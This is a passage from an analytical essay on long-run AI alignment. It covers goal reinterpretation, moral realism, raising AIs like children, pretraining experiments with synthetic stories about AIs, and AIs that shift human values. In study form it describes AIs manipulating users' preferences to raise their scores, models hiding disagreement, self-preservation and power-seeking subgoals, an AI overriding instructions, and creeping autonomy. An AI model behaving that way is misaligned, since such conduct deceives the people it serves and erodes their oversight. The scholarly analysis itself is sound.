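He takes that step because a very specific purpose would rule out useful changes, while a very general one, such as "attain maximum goodness", would give no guidance. He suggests constant reinterpretation as "a possible way out" and leaves the detailed analysis to another study. He gives the example of an animal whose drive to survive makes it look for food without dictating which food. But an animal that switches from berries to fish has changed its subgoal and kept its purpose. Bostrom also expects intelligent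 agents to change their subgoals constantly, and says that his argument for goal preservation applies only to final goals. A system that can explore and adapt without limit will surely form objectives that nobody gave it, but that doesn't make them final goals, just as a doctor who starts using a new drug still wants her patients to recover.

The distinction holds less well when the purpose is vague. Suppose that people tell an AI to help them flourish. It has to decide what flourishing is before it can act, and if it comes to believe that a good life consists mainly of achievement, it will treat a contented idler very differently. Its final goal has then changed for practical purposes, even though the wording hasn't. Dolgikh's argument is strongest here, and unfortunately human values are far more like flourishing than like winning at chess. Even so, reinterpretation need not lead the AI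 away from human values. He says that the system's interactions with its environment would drive the reinterpretation, but people are part of that environment, and an AI could treat their objections as evidence that it has misread its purpose.

The last step of Dolgikh's argument, which Dolgikh calls a conjecture, confuses speed with direction. Dolgikh writes the distance between human and artificial intelligence as an initial gap plus a term that depends on the difference in their rates of progress. But a difference in speed doesn't show that the gap will grow. For that to happen, the AI's values would have to keep moving in some direction with nothing to pull them back. A dog on a walk runs much faster than its owner and still comes home with him, because it keeps turning back.

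His conclusions vary in strength. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, a summary of the 2025 journal article, calls divergence a "logical consequence" of the properties that make open-ended intelligence possible. *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a summary of the companion paper, says that no feasible procedure can guarantee that the system's outlook will stay consistent with human values. The preprint says that runaway scenarios "cannot be excluded". His premises support the preprint's claim. They may also support the claim about guarantees, if the system really does evolve freely, but they don't show that divergence follows logically.

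*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that an algorithm cannot set its own goals, because its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on all come from outside. If so, Dolgikh's fourth step fails. But a program whose behaviour depends on its data can still start pursuing something harmful when the data change, whether or not the new goal counts as its own.

### Whether reason leads to morality

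Some people hope that greater intelligence would improve an AI's values, because a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is right and do it, however its makers had trained it. If there are moral facts, reasoning can discover them, and whoever understands them is moved to act on them, then better reasoners should come to agree about morality, as mathematicians in different countries agree about prime numbers. An AI that began with bad values might then improve as it became more intelligent. This hope has some basis, since argument has changed moral opinion before, and hardly anyone who thinks carefully about slavery now defends it.

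The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume raised a difficulty for the claim that reasoning can discover moral facts. He noticed that writers on morality moved from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how one followed from the other. An AI could know everything about physics, biology and human psychology, including exactly how much an action would hurt, and still need a further premise to conclude that it ought not to do it. So an AI wouldn't arrive at morality merely by getting better at science. This doesn't prove that there are no moral facts. Someone who believes in them can answer that we grasp the further premise directly through reason, perhaps as we grasp the axioms of arithmetic.

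Knowing a moral fact is different from being moved by it. A swindler can understand that fraud is wrong and use his understanding of honesty to look honest. An anthropologist can learn a village's taboos in detail without feeling bound by them. Hume held that a belief, even about what is good, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an AI could have perfect moral knowledge and use it only to predict what people will object to.

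Other philosophers reply that anyone who isn't moved by a moral fact hasn't fully understood it. Bostrom answers that an agent might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully, and by his definition it would be no less intelligent. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains like anyone else, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning how to get what he prefers.

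Bostrom's reply depends on being able to separate planning from moral understanding. That may be easy in an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand, but it is less obvious that an AI could outperform people at most intellectual work, including moral philosophy, without understanding what moral philosophy is about. Bostrom's other defence doesn't require the AI to lack this understanding. An agent might be motivated by a moral fact and still have a lasting desire strong enough to override that motivation, as people sometimes do.

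The hopeful argument works best for an agent that already wants to do what is right. Such an agent would treat a moral discovery as information about how to get what it wants, so more intelligence would make it morally better. We would still need to give an AI good values in the first place, but the argument is a reason to think that an AI that starts with decent values might improve with time.

Convergence on moral facts would also differ from alignment unless the aim was to align AI with moral truth. Gabriel aims for fair principles instead. Suppose a pig's suffering matters morally nearly as much as a person's. An AI that discovered this and acted on it might shut down the farms its owners had told it to run.

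## Treating an AI as a child or a loved one

An AI that starts with decent values might improve as it learns, but someone has to give it those values first. People already pass on values by raising children. Many have therefore suggested treating an AI like a member of the family, by teaching it patiently, showing it affection, and giving it more freedom as it matures, in the hope that it will still care about people once it has outgrown them. Most people who surpass their parents in strength and knowledge don't turn on them, so the proposal seems to have a long record of success.

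### From Turing's child machine to Claude

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He presumed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the program would be easy to write. He expected educating it to take about as much work as educating a human child. Turing's goal was intelligence rather than good character, but later writers adopted his method and included moral education.

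*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent version. Developers now first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and only afterwards train it to behave well. Aydin and colleagues compare that second stage to putting lipstick on a pig, because users can easily get round it. They would teach values from the start by rewriting the training data as the experiences of a single "I". Instead of the text of *Moby-Dick* alone, the model would be given a scene in which the narrator sits down to read the book. It would learn forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land, and it would meet simple definitions of honesty long before dilemmas in medicine and law. They hope that knowledge and values would become so entangled that the model could hardly use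 one without the other.

Aydin and colleagues ran no experiments, and they accept that the method may not be enough by itself. Nobody could rewrite so much text by hand, so an existing model would have to act as the teacher, and the new model would learn everything from one whose own alignment is superficial. They answer that such a teacher behaves well as long as nobody is trying to trick it. But if the teacher's values are slightly wrong and the method works, the new model would learn the same wrong values and hold them more firmly.

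The philosopher Amanda Askell, who leads the team that shapes Claude's character at Anthropic, compares her job to a parent's, according to Mint's *This philosopher is teaching AI to have morals*. She told Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that developers should at the very least teach models to be good in the way we teach people, and that "skipping that step seems kind of crazy". She is the main author of *Claude's constitution*, a long document describing who Claude should be. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that the people who create powerful AI have a chance to help it "embody the best in humanity". Lawfare, a website on law and security, quotes the document on the choice between giving Claude clear rules and "cultivating good judgment and sound values", and Anthropic chose to cultivate judgment.

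As an argument for long-run alignment, the analogy needs four premises:

1. A good upbringing gives children good values.
2. An AI would respond to upbringing much as a child does.
3. Values acquired this way last after the child has surpassed the parent.
4. Respect for the child's agency, meaning its freedom to judge and choose for itself, makes those values stronger.

Askell also told Valentine that models need to be very responsive to human oversight for now, which suggests she is not sure that their upbringing has worked.

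### How much a home explains

Parents tend to credit or blame themselves for how their children turn out. Researchers study twins to find out how much of that credit or blame is justified. Identical twins share all their genes, non-identical twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up in the same home. Let *g* be the share of the differences between people that comes from genes, and *s* the share that comes from what children in the same home have in common, such as parents, income and neighbourhood. In the simplest model, the correlation is *g* + *s* between identical twins and *g*/2 + *s* between non-identical twins.

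Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, published in 2015, combined 2,748 studies of 17,804 traits. The average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for non-identical ones, so:

*g* = 2 × (0.64 − 0.34) = 0.60

*s* = 2 × 0.34 − 0.64 = 0.04

By this calculation, the shared home explains 4% of the differences between people. The remaining 36% comes from what the twins don't share, which includes separate friends and teachers, chance, and measurement error. The studies' published estimates for the home average 17%. Polderman and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how researchers chose their models, because researchers tended to include a term for the shared home only when their data pointed to one. The published figure for social values is higher, at 27%, and the correlations for religion and spirituality also suggest that the home has a substantial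 effect.

So parents seem to influence values more than they influence most traits, but a good home is far from certain to produce a particular set of values. One assumption behind the figures, as *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* explains, is that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. If that is false, the calculation overstates the influence of genes and understates that of upbringing.

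Teaching can also still work when the home explains little of the difference between people. If every family successfully taught its children not to steal, that lesson would explain none of the difference. Twin studies compare only existing homes, and a third of the studies used American twins. No parent controls everything a child hears, but developers come much closer to that kind of control over an AI. Low figures for parents are therefore weak evidence that developers would fail. They are better evidence against using the family as a reason for confidence about AI, because they suggest that much of what parents credit to their own efforts was already in the child.

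### A lever without its machine

Yudkowsky based his objection on this point in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences. He describes a science-fiction story in which a captain finds a lever on an alien ship that makes the ship pass through solid rock. The captain pries the lever off and takes it to his own ship, expecting it to work there. Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to raise an AI in a loving family make the same mistake. He argues that kindness and occasional scolding work on human children through machinery that evolution built into them over millions of years. People overlook this machinery because every child has it, whereas upbringings vary.

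The machinery that makes a child kind when treated kindly has to be complicated. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way of sensing cold and a connection between the two. Similarly, the child must inherit both the capacity for kindness and the response that brings it out. Yudkowsky illustrates the need for this inheritance with the suggestion "Try raising a fish as a Mormon." Children also don't simply copy what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages turn it into a proper language with its own grammar, and Soviet schools and posters failed to produce the selfless workers the state wanted.

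The objection applies equally to treating an AI as a friend or a spouse. People tend to return kindness, and Yudkowsky argues that evolution favoured this because it benefits creatures that meet repeatedly. An AI without this tendency could receive any amount of affection and not return it. In his example, an AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips will still have that goal after being raised by loving parents. The objection also weakens Turing's comparison of a child's brain to a notebook, because education can do little with a mind that has little mechanism.

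Yudkowsky was writing about hand-coded programs, however, and asked whether programmers would really write out a child's emotional responses "line by line". A language model instead learns such responses from text in which people praise, scold, forgive and grow up, so training may supply some of the machinery that Yudkowsky thought was missing.

*Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that nobody had designed, and that these influenced misbehaviour such as blackmail and flattery. The report deserves some caution because it is a press release from a company that sells emotion technology for AI. Even if it is accurate, the finding is not wholly reassuring, since the human writing that models learn from is full of spite as well as kindness.

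*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that imitating a trait is different from having it. An AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk. The distinction is clear for drunkenness, which requires alcohol and a body, but less obvious for patience. If an AI behaved patiently in every situation, the people dealing with it would have little reason to care whether the patience was real. However, it is hard to know how the AI would behave in every situation, since many different aims could produce the same imitation.

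In an interview for Vox, Sigal Samuel asked Askell how she knew she was shaping Claude's soul and not just the kind of soul Claude pretends to have. Askell answered that she wanted "more and better science around this".

### Raising the same model four times

Nobody can bring up the same child several times to see what difference it makes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did roughly that with language models. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and varied only what the text said about AI:

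- One version read ordinary web text.
- One read web text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI.
- One read ordinary web text plus invented documents about AIs that choose to do harm.
- One read ordinary web text plus invented documents about AIs that face the same temptations and choose well.

The invented documents, which included news articles, research papers and science fiction, made up about 1% of the text. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers kept situations like the other 1,503 out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them. The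 table shows the share of harmful choices.

| What the model read | Situations like those in the documents | Held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Including good examples therefore worked much better than leaving out bad ones, and it also worked in situations the examples had not covered. All four models then received the same further training in conversation and safety. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Early training text can evidently affect how a model behaves later, as supporters of the upbringing approach would expect.

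The timing fits the analogy less well. Without the added instruction, the rate after the further training was 13.2% for models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs throughout, and 15.2% for models that saw them only in the last 1% of pretraining. There is little sign of formative early years, and little support for the view of Aydin and colleagues that values have to be taught from the first token. Late training is convenient for developers, who can add the documents to a model they already have, but it raises a concern for long-run alignment. If a small amount of late training can instil good behaviour, a small amount of later training might remove it, and stories about harmful AIs did cause lasting damage when the researchers added them late.

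Tice and colleagues did not retrain their models many times, so how long the effect lasts is unknown. In their tests, the good examples did not protect a model against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Surprisingly, after the further training, the model first trained on text about harmful AIs behaved better than the one first trained on ordinary text, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to correct in a model that already represents it clearly.

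The 45% for ordinary text may also reflect confusion more than bad character, since a model that answered at random would choose harmfully 50% of the time. The models were small, and the researchers could train each version only once. They used none of the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on. Most importantly, picking the better of two written options shows that a model has learned what a well-behaved AI would do, but not whether it would do the same with real power and something to gain.

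### Grown children live among equals

Well-raised children who stay good after surpassing their parents still live among other adults who can check them. A son may be stronger than his father, but he is not stronger than the whole village. He has neighbours, an employer and the police to think about, so we can't tell from his good conduct how much of it comes from his values. Better evidence would come from people whom nobody could check. Nero was tutored by the philosopher Seneca, but as emperor he had his mother killed and ordered Seneca to kill himself. Marcus Aurelius also had excellent tutors and ruled far better. His upbringing may have helped, but such different results suggest that a good education doesn't reliably produce a good ruler.

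Highly capable AIs would be closer to the emperors. According to Mint, Askell believes that "checks and balances" in society will keep AI models under control despite occasional failures. That is reasonable while people can still tell when a model has gone wrong and can stop it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, doubts that people will keep that ability. He told Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, that people won't keep control of much smarter systems simply by outthinking them. Other AIs might check these systems as equals, but that only helps if the AIs doing the checking are aligned themselves.

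The influence of a childhood home may also fade in ordinary adults. Polderman and colleagues found that twins resemble each other less after adolescence, and that the estimated effect of their shared home also falls. A grown child surpasses her parents by very little compared with how far people expect a superintelligence to surpass humans. She still eats, falls ill, grows old and wants company, and these experiences keep reminding her of much of what her parents cared about, but an AI need not have such reminders.

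### The AI as the mother

Hinton's own proposal reverses the roles, with AI as the mother and people as the babies. Dupré's *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* describes an August 2025 talk in which Hinton argued that any smart AI agent would soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and that people could not hope to dominate it. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts".

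This avoids a weakness of the child analogy, because the more capable party now does the caring. It also addresses self-modification. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that Hinton wants an AI that could rewrite its own code but would not want to remove its concern for people. A mother whose baby is crying may want to sleep, but she would not want to lose the instinct that gets her out of bed, because she knows the baby would suffer. Gandhi refuses the pill for the same reason, and this argument has the same limits.

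A baby's cry is also an example of one of Yudkowsky's levers. It moves mothers because evolution made them responsive to it, but it has no effect on a crocodile. Hinton wants developers to build this response into AI, and doesn't claim that crying would work on today's systems. He thinks developers may succeed because people are still in control, but he has not explained how they would do it. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* quotes him calling the idea "the best I can do here, so far".

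Dupré objects that the maternal instinct may not exist in the form Hinton needs. Many mothers feel no immediate bond with a newborn, and research suggests the bond often develops over time. Hinton himself mentioned that mothers face social pressure to look after their children. If their care depends partly on what other adults would think, then pressure from equals also helps keep mothers good, and a superhuman AI would not face that pressure.

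Even a perfect mother overrules her baby, for example by taking soap out of his mouth while he screams. An AI like her would serve people's interests as it understood them, and it would regularly ignore their instructions. Babies also grow up and start making their own decisions, whereas one of Hinton's slides, according to BetaKit, referred to people realising "their full but rather limited potential". The arrangement might last, but people would remain dependent on the AI.

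### Freedom to reject the lesson

Supporters of upbringing often add that an AI will hold its values more firmly if people respect it. Askell makes a case of this kind in a Wall Street Journal profile, which Rambler's *Зачем Anthropic нанял доктора философии для обучения Claude* summarises in Russian. She thinks a model trained to constantly doubt and criticise itself will be less willing to tell people unwelcome truths or contradict false claims, much as a child raised that way might grow up terrified of mistakes. Another reason to think she is right is that a model that understands why it holds its values can use those reasons to resist when someone tells it to behave differently, whereas a model that behaves well only because it was told to has no defence.

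But an agent that can really examine its values may decide they are flawed. If developers have made it unable to drop them, they haven't given it agency over them. Respecting an AI's agency may make its values harder for other people to overturn, but only by accepting that the AI might overturn them itself. It may never do so, but its freedom doesn't guarantee that it will keep them.

In *A New Kind of Entity*, Askell's interviewer points out a dark reading of the constitution's aim that Claude hold its values as its own, in which a parent controls a child so much that the child takes the parent's values for its own. Askell says some people worry that models with their own values will act on them in the world, and she calls this "the inherent challenge at the bedrock of the whole constitutional approach".

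Parents extend freedom gradually. A girl who comes home on time at fifteen gets a later curfew at sixteen. This works because her parents can see when she comes in, and because she doesn't change very much in a year. An AI's good record would come mostly from the period when people could still check and stop it. They would have to use that record to predict what it would do once they couldn't, so they would be giving it the most freedom when they were least able to tell whether it deserved it.

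### A daughter who leaves the faith

Suppose two devout parents raise a daughter in their religion. They pray with her, send her to a religious school and teach her that lying is a serious sin. They are also kind, and they answer her questions as honestly as they can. At university she studies ancient history and comes to think the scriptures don't describe what happened. At 26 she tells her parents that she no longer believes.

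Her upbringing succeeded in part. She still visits the sick, and she left partly because her parents had taught her not to claim things she thought were false. Two of the values they gave her, honesty and faith, came into conflict, and she resolved the conflict in a way they would not have chosen. We can't tell from the twin studies how likely this was. If the home strongly affects religion, children from devout homes will be religious more often than others, but many of them could still leave.

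The parents could have given her less freedom by choosing her friends and forbidding the history course. She might then have kept her faith, or she might have kept attending services without believing, and her parents would have seen no difference. Because they let her speak freely, they at least found out that she no longer believed. Developers who punish a model whenever it expresses disagreement run a similar risk, since the model may learn to stop expressing it. Unlike the parents, though, developers can look inside the model, repeat its training with one thing changed, and, if the model doesn't resist, retrain it when they dislike the outcome.

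The daughter's parents can also read the books that changed her mind. They may decide she is mistaken or begin to have doubts of their own, but either way they can follow the argument. The developers of a highly capable AI might not be able to follow its reasons for giving up something they had taught it. The daughter's loss of faith brings her parents only some grief and an empty place at the service, because she has no power over how they live. Whether it counts as a failure depends on whether they were trying to pass on their beliefs or to raise someone who could improve on them.

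## When human values change too

The parents in the last example could say what their daughter had departed from because their own faith had not changed, but a whole society's values do change. In 1700 Samuel Sewall, a judge in Boston, published a pamphlet against slavery. Few of his neighbours agreed with him, though almost everyone in Boston would now. Anyone measuring how far an AI has diverged from human values therefore has to say whose values they mean and from which year.

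### Present, reflective and future values

Developers could fix an AI's values to those people hold when it is built. They could instead aim it at the values people would reach after long reflection with better information, or have it follow whatever people come to value.

Suppose Bostonians had built a highly capable AI in 1700 and fixed its values to those of the majority. It would have protected slaveholders' property and treated Samuel Sewall's antislavery pamphlet as an error to correct. If it had done this well, slavery might have lasted much longer, even though the AI would have stayed aligned with the values it was given. Some of today's common opinions will probably look as bad in 2300, but nobody knows which ones.

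An AI aimed at reflective values might have sided with Sewall. Yudkowsky proposed a target of this kind in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. But nobody has done the reflecting, so the AI has to predict the result, and people can't easily check its prediction. If it predicted that people would stop caring about privacy after a thousand years of thought, it might start taking down their curtains today, and it could attribute their objections to not having thought for long enough. The result may also depend on which arguments people hear first, in which case there is no single result to predict.

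An AI that follows people's values as they change leaves the final decision to them, but it may also influence those values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then eat badly and be truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

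People also disagree with one another at any given time. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, a research group's summary of an article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, covers three current alignment methods: polling large numbers of people, training on people's ratings, and training on written principles. Schuster and Kilov argue that where reasonable people disagree about morality, none of these methods gives an AI's controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy.

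### Großmann's three claims

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, treats the missing target as the first of several obstacles. Gerrit Großmann, who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes three claims:

1. Alignment is not well defined, because people's intentions and values don't supply a unique, static target.
2. Where someone does specify a target, nobody can guarantee in general that a complex AI will meet it in open-ended use, partly because verification has limits.
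3. Even AIs that met their targets could do serious harm, since aligned systems can behave badly as a group.

Großmann begins his case for the first claim by objecting that people use "misaligned" loosely. Nobody can observe an intention directly, so after a disaster people can always say they never intended it, and "misaligned" comes to mean "turned out badly". He imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its developers would have been delighted, but if Transformers later did great damage to society, a test based on consequences would make that AI misaligned in retrospect. He thinks people should instead set the target in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted.

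But someone then has to specify the target, and Großmann finds this difficult for three reasons: someone must decide what the AI ought to aim at, someone must find out what people want and what effects actions will have, and the answers change over time. Even a small task can require a moral judgement. When researchers removed gender bias from a program's word associations, they had no formula for identifying which links were stereotypes. They deleted the link between "receptionist" and "female" and kept the one between "queen" and "female".

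This shows that there is no single correct target, but it doesn't mean that any target will do. People disagree about what makes a good diet, but they still agree that some diets are bad. A target can also change without being hard to follow, as when a good secretary keeps up with a manager who changes her mind every week.

The secretary's job becomes much harder to judge if he is changing her mind. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI's actions change the values by which people later evaluate it. His example is that living with AI systems may gradually make people more willing to let AIs act on their own. Suppose an AI took slightly more freedom each year than people had meant to give it, and people got used to it at the same speed. They would say they were satisfied in every annual survey. The AI would stay close to people's current values, but after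 thirty years it might be very far from the values they started with.

Großmann does not measure how large this effect is, and people's opinions of AI have many other causes. His title is also stronger than his argument, since he accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Performative target shift still matters more for long-run alignment than the rest of his first claim, because anyone who compared an AI only with current opinion would miss the divergence.

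### Why there is no neutral standard

Carroll and colleagues model this problem mathematically. Reinforcement learning normally trains an AI to maximise a score calculated by a fixed rule. In their model, the score for an action also depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action may therefore score well under one state of mind and badly under another, and the AI's actions can change θ.

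In their simplest example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his original state of mind, Bob rates this at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates it at +100 each time, and if the AI stops, he goes back to normal. Count leaving the original Bob alone as 0. If Bob's opinion at each moment supplies the score, showing him conspiracy theories for *n* steps earns

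−100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2)

This is more than 0 from the third step, so the AI converts him. The best policy is to leave him alone if every step is scored by the original Bob's opinions, and to keep him a believer if every step is scored by the believer's opinions.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. We can calculate which policy is best under each standard, but someone still has to choose the standard. Knowing more about Bob wouldn't help, because the model already assumes complete knowledge of his preferences. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. If the story were about piano lessons that a child hates until she can play, rather than conspiracy theories, many people would want the AI to carry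 on.

Asking Bob whether he approves doesn't settle the matter either, because he ends up approving whether the AI leaves him alone or converts him.

A fixed standard has problems of its own. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that scores everything by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all:

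| Whose opinions score the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's own at each moment | Changing the person often pays |
| The person's own at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's own at the start | The AI may lock these opinions in, or make the later person miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help the person improve on them, and may still influence the person badly |
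| The person's own at each moment, with no influence allowed | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's own at each moment, looking only one step ahead | The AI ignores later harm and is less capable |
| One set chosen as correct, such as extrapolated volition | Someone has to choose it |
| All those the person could come to have, which must each rate the AI's conduct at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

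The last standard gives special status to the life the person would have had without the AI, so it is less neutral than it looks. That life isn't obviously better, especially if the AI is a teacher or a therapist.

One of their theorems covers a predictable world in which a person has two possible states of mind and the AI can move the person permanently from one to the other. If the move raises the average score afterwards by any fixed margin, an AI that scores itself by the person's current opinion at each step will make the move if it plans far enough ahead. Suppose changing the person's mind lowers the score by *c* once and raises it by *g* at every later step. The gains make up for the loss after *c*/*g* steps, and an AI with no end date will always have enough steps. Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, since an AI that looked only one step ahead would choose clickbait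 and later lose the user's trust.

These examples were invented to show that each standard can fail, so they aren't evidence of how often real assistants will manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways both sides find acceptable, without a theory of which wishes should count.

### Advice from ants

Even people whose values never changed might have no view about options they can't imagine. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, uses an analogy in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He supposes that ants had somehow aligned humans with what ants want, as ants understand it, and writes short fictional memoirs by those humans.

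In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters. They are better at this work than any ant, and they find it deeply satisfying. But they never do any science, because nothing the ants understand calls for it. When a disease starts killing colonies, the humans have no idea what to do, and they aren't especially troubled. The ants die even though the humans have served them well by the ants' own concepts.

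Allowing the humans more freedom brings other problems. In one memoir, the humans breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the colonies, because killing anteaters satisfies them. The ants couldn't understand an anteater farm even if someone tried to explain it. In another memoir, the humans understand the fungal disease infecting the ants, but may take only actions that an ant would recognise. They can lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

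The last memoir describes something close to the reflective target. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides, after some controversy, that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaningful answer, because an ant that could understand it would have to be very different from real ants.

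People can limit a more capable AI to doing what they understand, but they then lose most of the benefit of its help. If they let it interpret their wishes instead, much of the outcome depends on the AI's own judgement. As the capability gap widened, people's values would directly settle a smaller share of the AI's choices. The AI might decide most of the future by itself without going against anything people cared about or had a view on.

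People have an advantage over Conitzer's ants because they can describe the results they want without understanding how to achieve them. A patient can ask a surgeon to keep her able to walk without knowing any anatomy. The anteater farms show how this can go wrong if the description is slightly off. But a patient can also ask questions afterwards and learn from the answers. Conitzer considers whether people, with effort and help from AI, could always learn enough to contribute to decisions. He finds it fairly plausible that human understanding will keep growing, but sees no reason to be confident that it will reach everything important. He also allows that people might settle for a limited AI, as long as they admit what opportunities they are giving up.

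### Descendants with different values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should tolerate some divergence, because they have never controlled their descendants' values. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts a debate in which Hanson says circumstances pushed people into farmers' values, such as obedience and respect for hierarchy, and growing wealth has since let them return partway to foragers' values. His most confident prediction is that "our descendants will be adaptive to their circumstances". If so, human values would keep changing even without AI, and an AI with unfamiliar values would differ from us as our other descendants would.

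Hanson's opponent in the debate, Katja, uses broccoli as an example. She enjoys it and wouldn't mind coming to enjoy some other food instead, but she would mind no longer caring whether she had food she enjoyed. When Hanson asks which change worries her, she suggests AIs that "just want to make profit". He replies that people already want profit, but this overlooks the word "just", since people also want friends, music and sleep.

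According to a comment on *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*, Hanson thinks AIs that are aligned only in the way people are would speed up the drift in human values. He fears that preventing the drift altogether could mean a "quiet civilization" that doesn't settle other stars within the next billion years, and he would rather allow some change.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, has replied that value drift can be harmful even if it is normal. Suppose human values would drift even without AI, until our descendants created a world containing nothing we would recognise as valuable. That would be a reason to steer the future more carefully rather than to worry less about AI, since much of value could be lost either way. But Carlsmith is uneasy that this reasoning would give anyone who believed it a motive to control everybody. If slightly different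 values would ruin the future once someone pursued them with enough power, then other people's values might ruin it too.

How values change also matters. Most people who now side with Sewall would say that the change since 1700 was an improvement, and that his neighbours could have come to see why. They would think differently of a change that happened because people who kept the old values went out of business. According to the comment, Hanson doesn't think arguments are the strongest pressure on values, which makes his tolerance of drift harder to share.

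### Aligning an AI with a process

If how values change matters more than where they end up, an AI could be aligned with a way of making decisions. Gabriel and Keeling argue in *A Matter of Principle?* that telling an AI to be helpful, honest and harmless gives it too little guidance and ignores the need to justify AI systems to the people they affect. In a talk on the paper, Gabriel (2025) proposed aligning AI with whatever principles fair processes produce. People could then replace a principle without making the AI misaligned, as long as it accepted the new one.

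Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but objects that people now have to define a fair process instead. That's true, but people often agree on a procedure when they can't agree on the result. Losing candidates, for example, usually accept the count. Even agreed principles leave many cases undecided. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to findings that in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train models, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. Someone has to interpret them case by case, as judges do with laws.

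*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), a self-described highly speculative blog post, proposes that an AI protect the people and institutions needed for moral thinking to continue, along with a minimum level of welfare for every being that matters morally. An AI built this way in 1700 would have had to leave Sewall free to publish, whatever the majority thought of him.

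Großmann himself ends up close to this position. He favours defining value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents", and he rejects the idea that anyone can solve the problem once and for all. If human values keep changing, people can't finish aligning AI, but they can keep working on it, as they keep revising laws.

They could do so only while they still decided how the target moved. An AI like Alice's assistant could shape the public's opinions and then obey every vote, and the voting might still look fair. A fair process would therefore need rules about how an AI may influence the people taking part. Carroll and colleagues' results suggest that nobody can derive those rules from people's preferences alone, so people would have to decide which kinds of influence to accept, and revisit that decision as AI became more persuasive.

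## Whether trained values hold beyond human ability

Whichever target people choose, they have to teach it to an AI using cases they can judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like those. This works well for a birthday poem but badly for a vaccine design that no biologist can follow. A highly capable AI would do a lot of work like that, so the values it learned from cases people could judge would also have to guide it in cases they couldn't.

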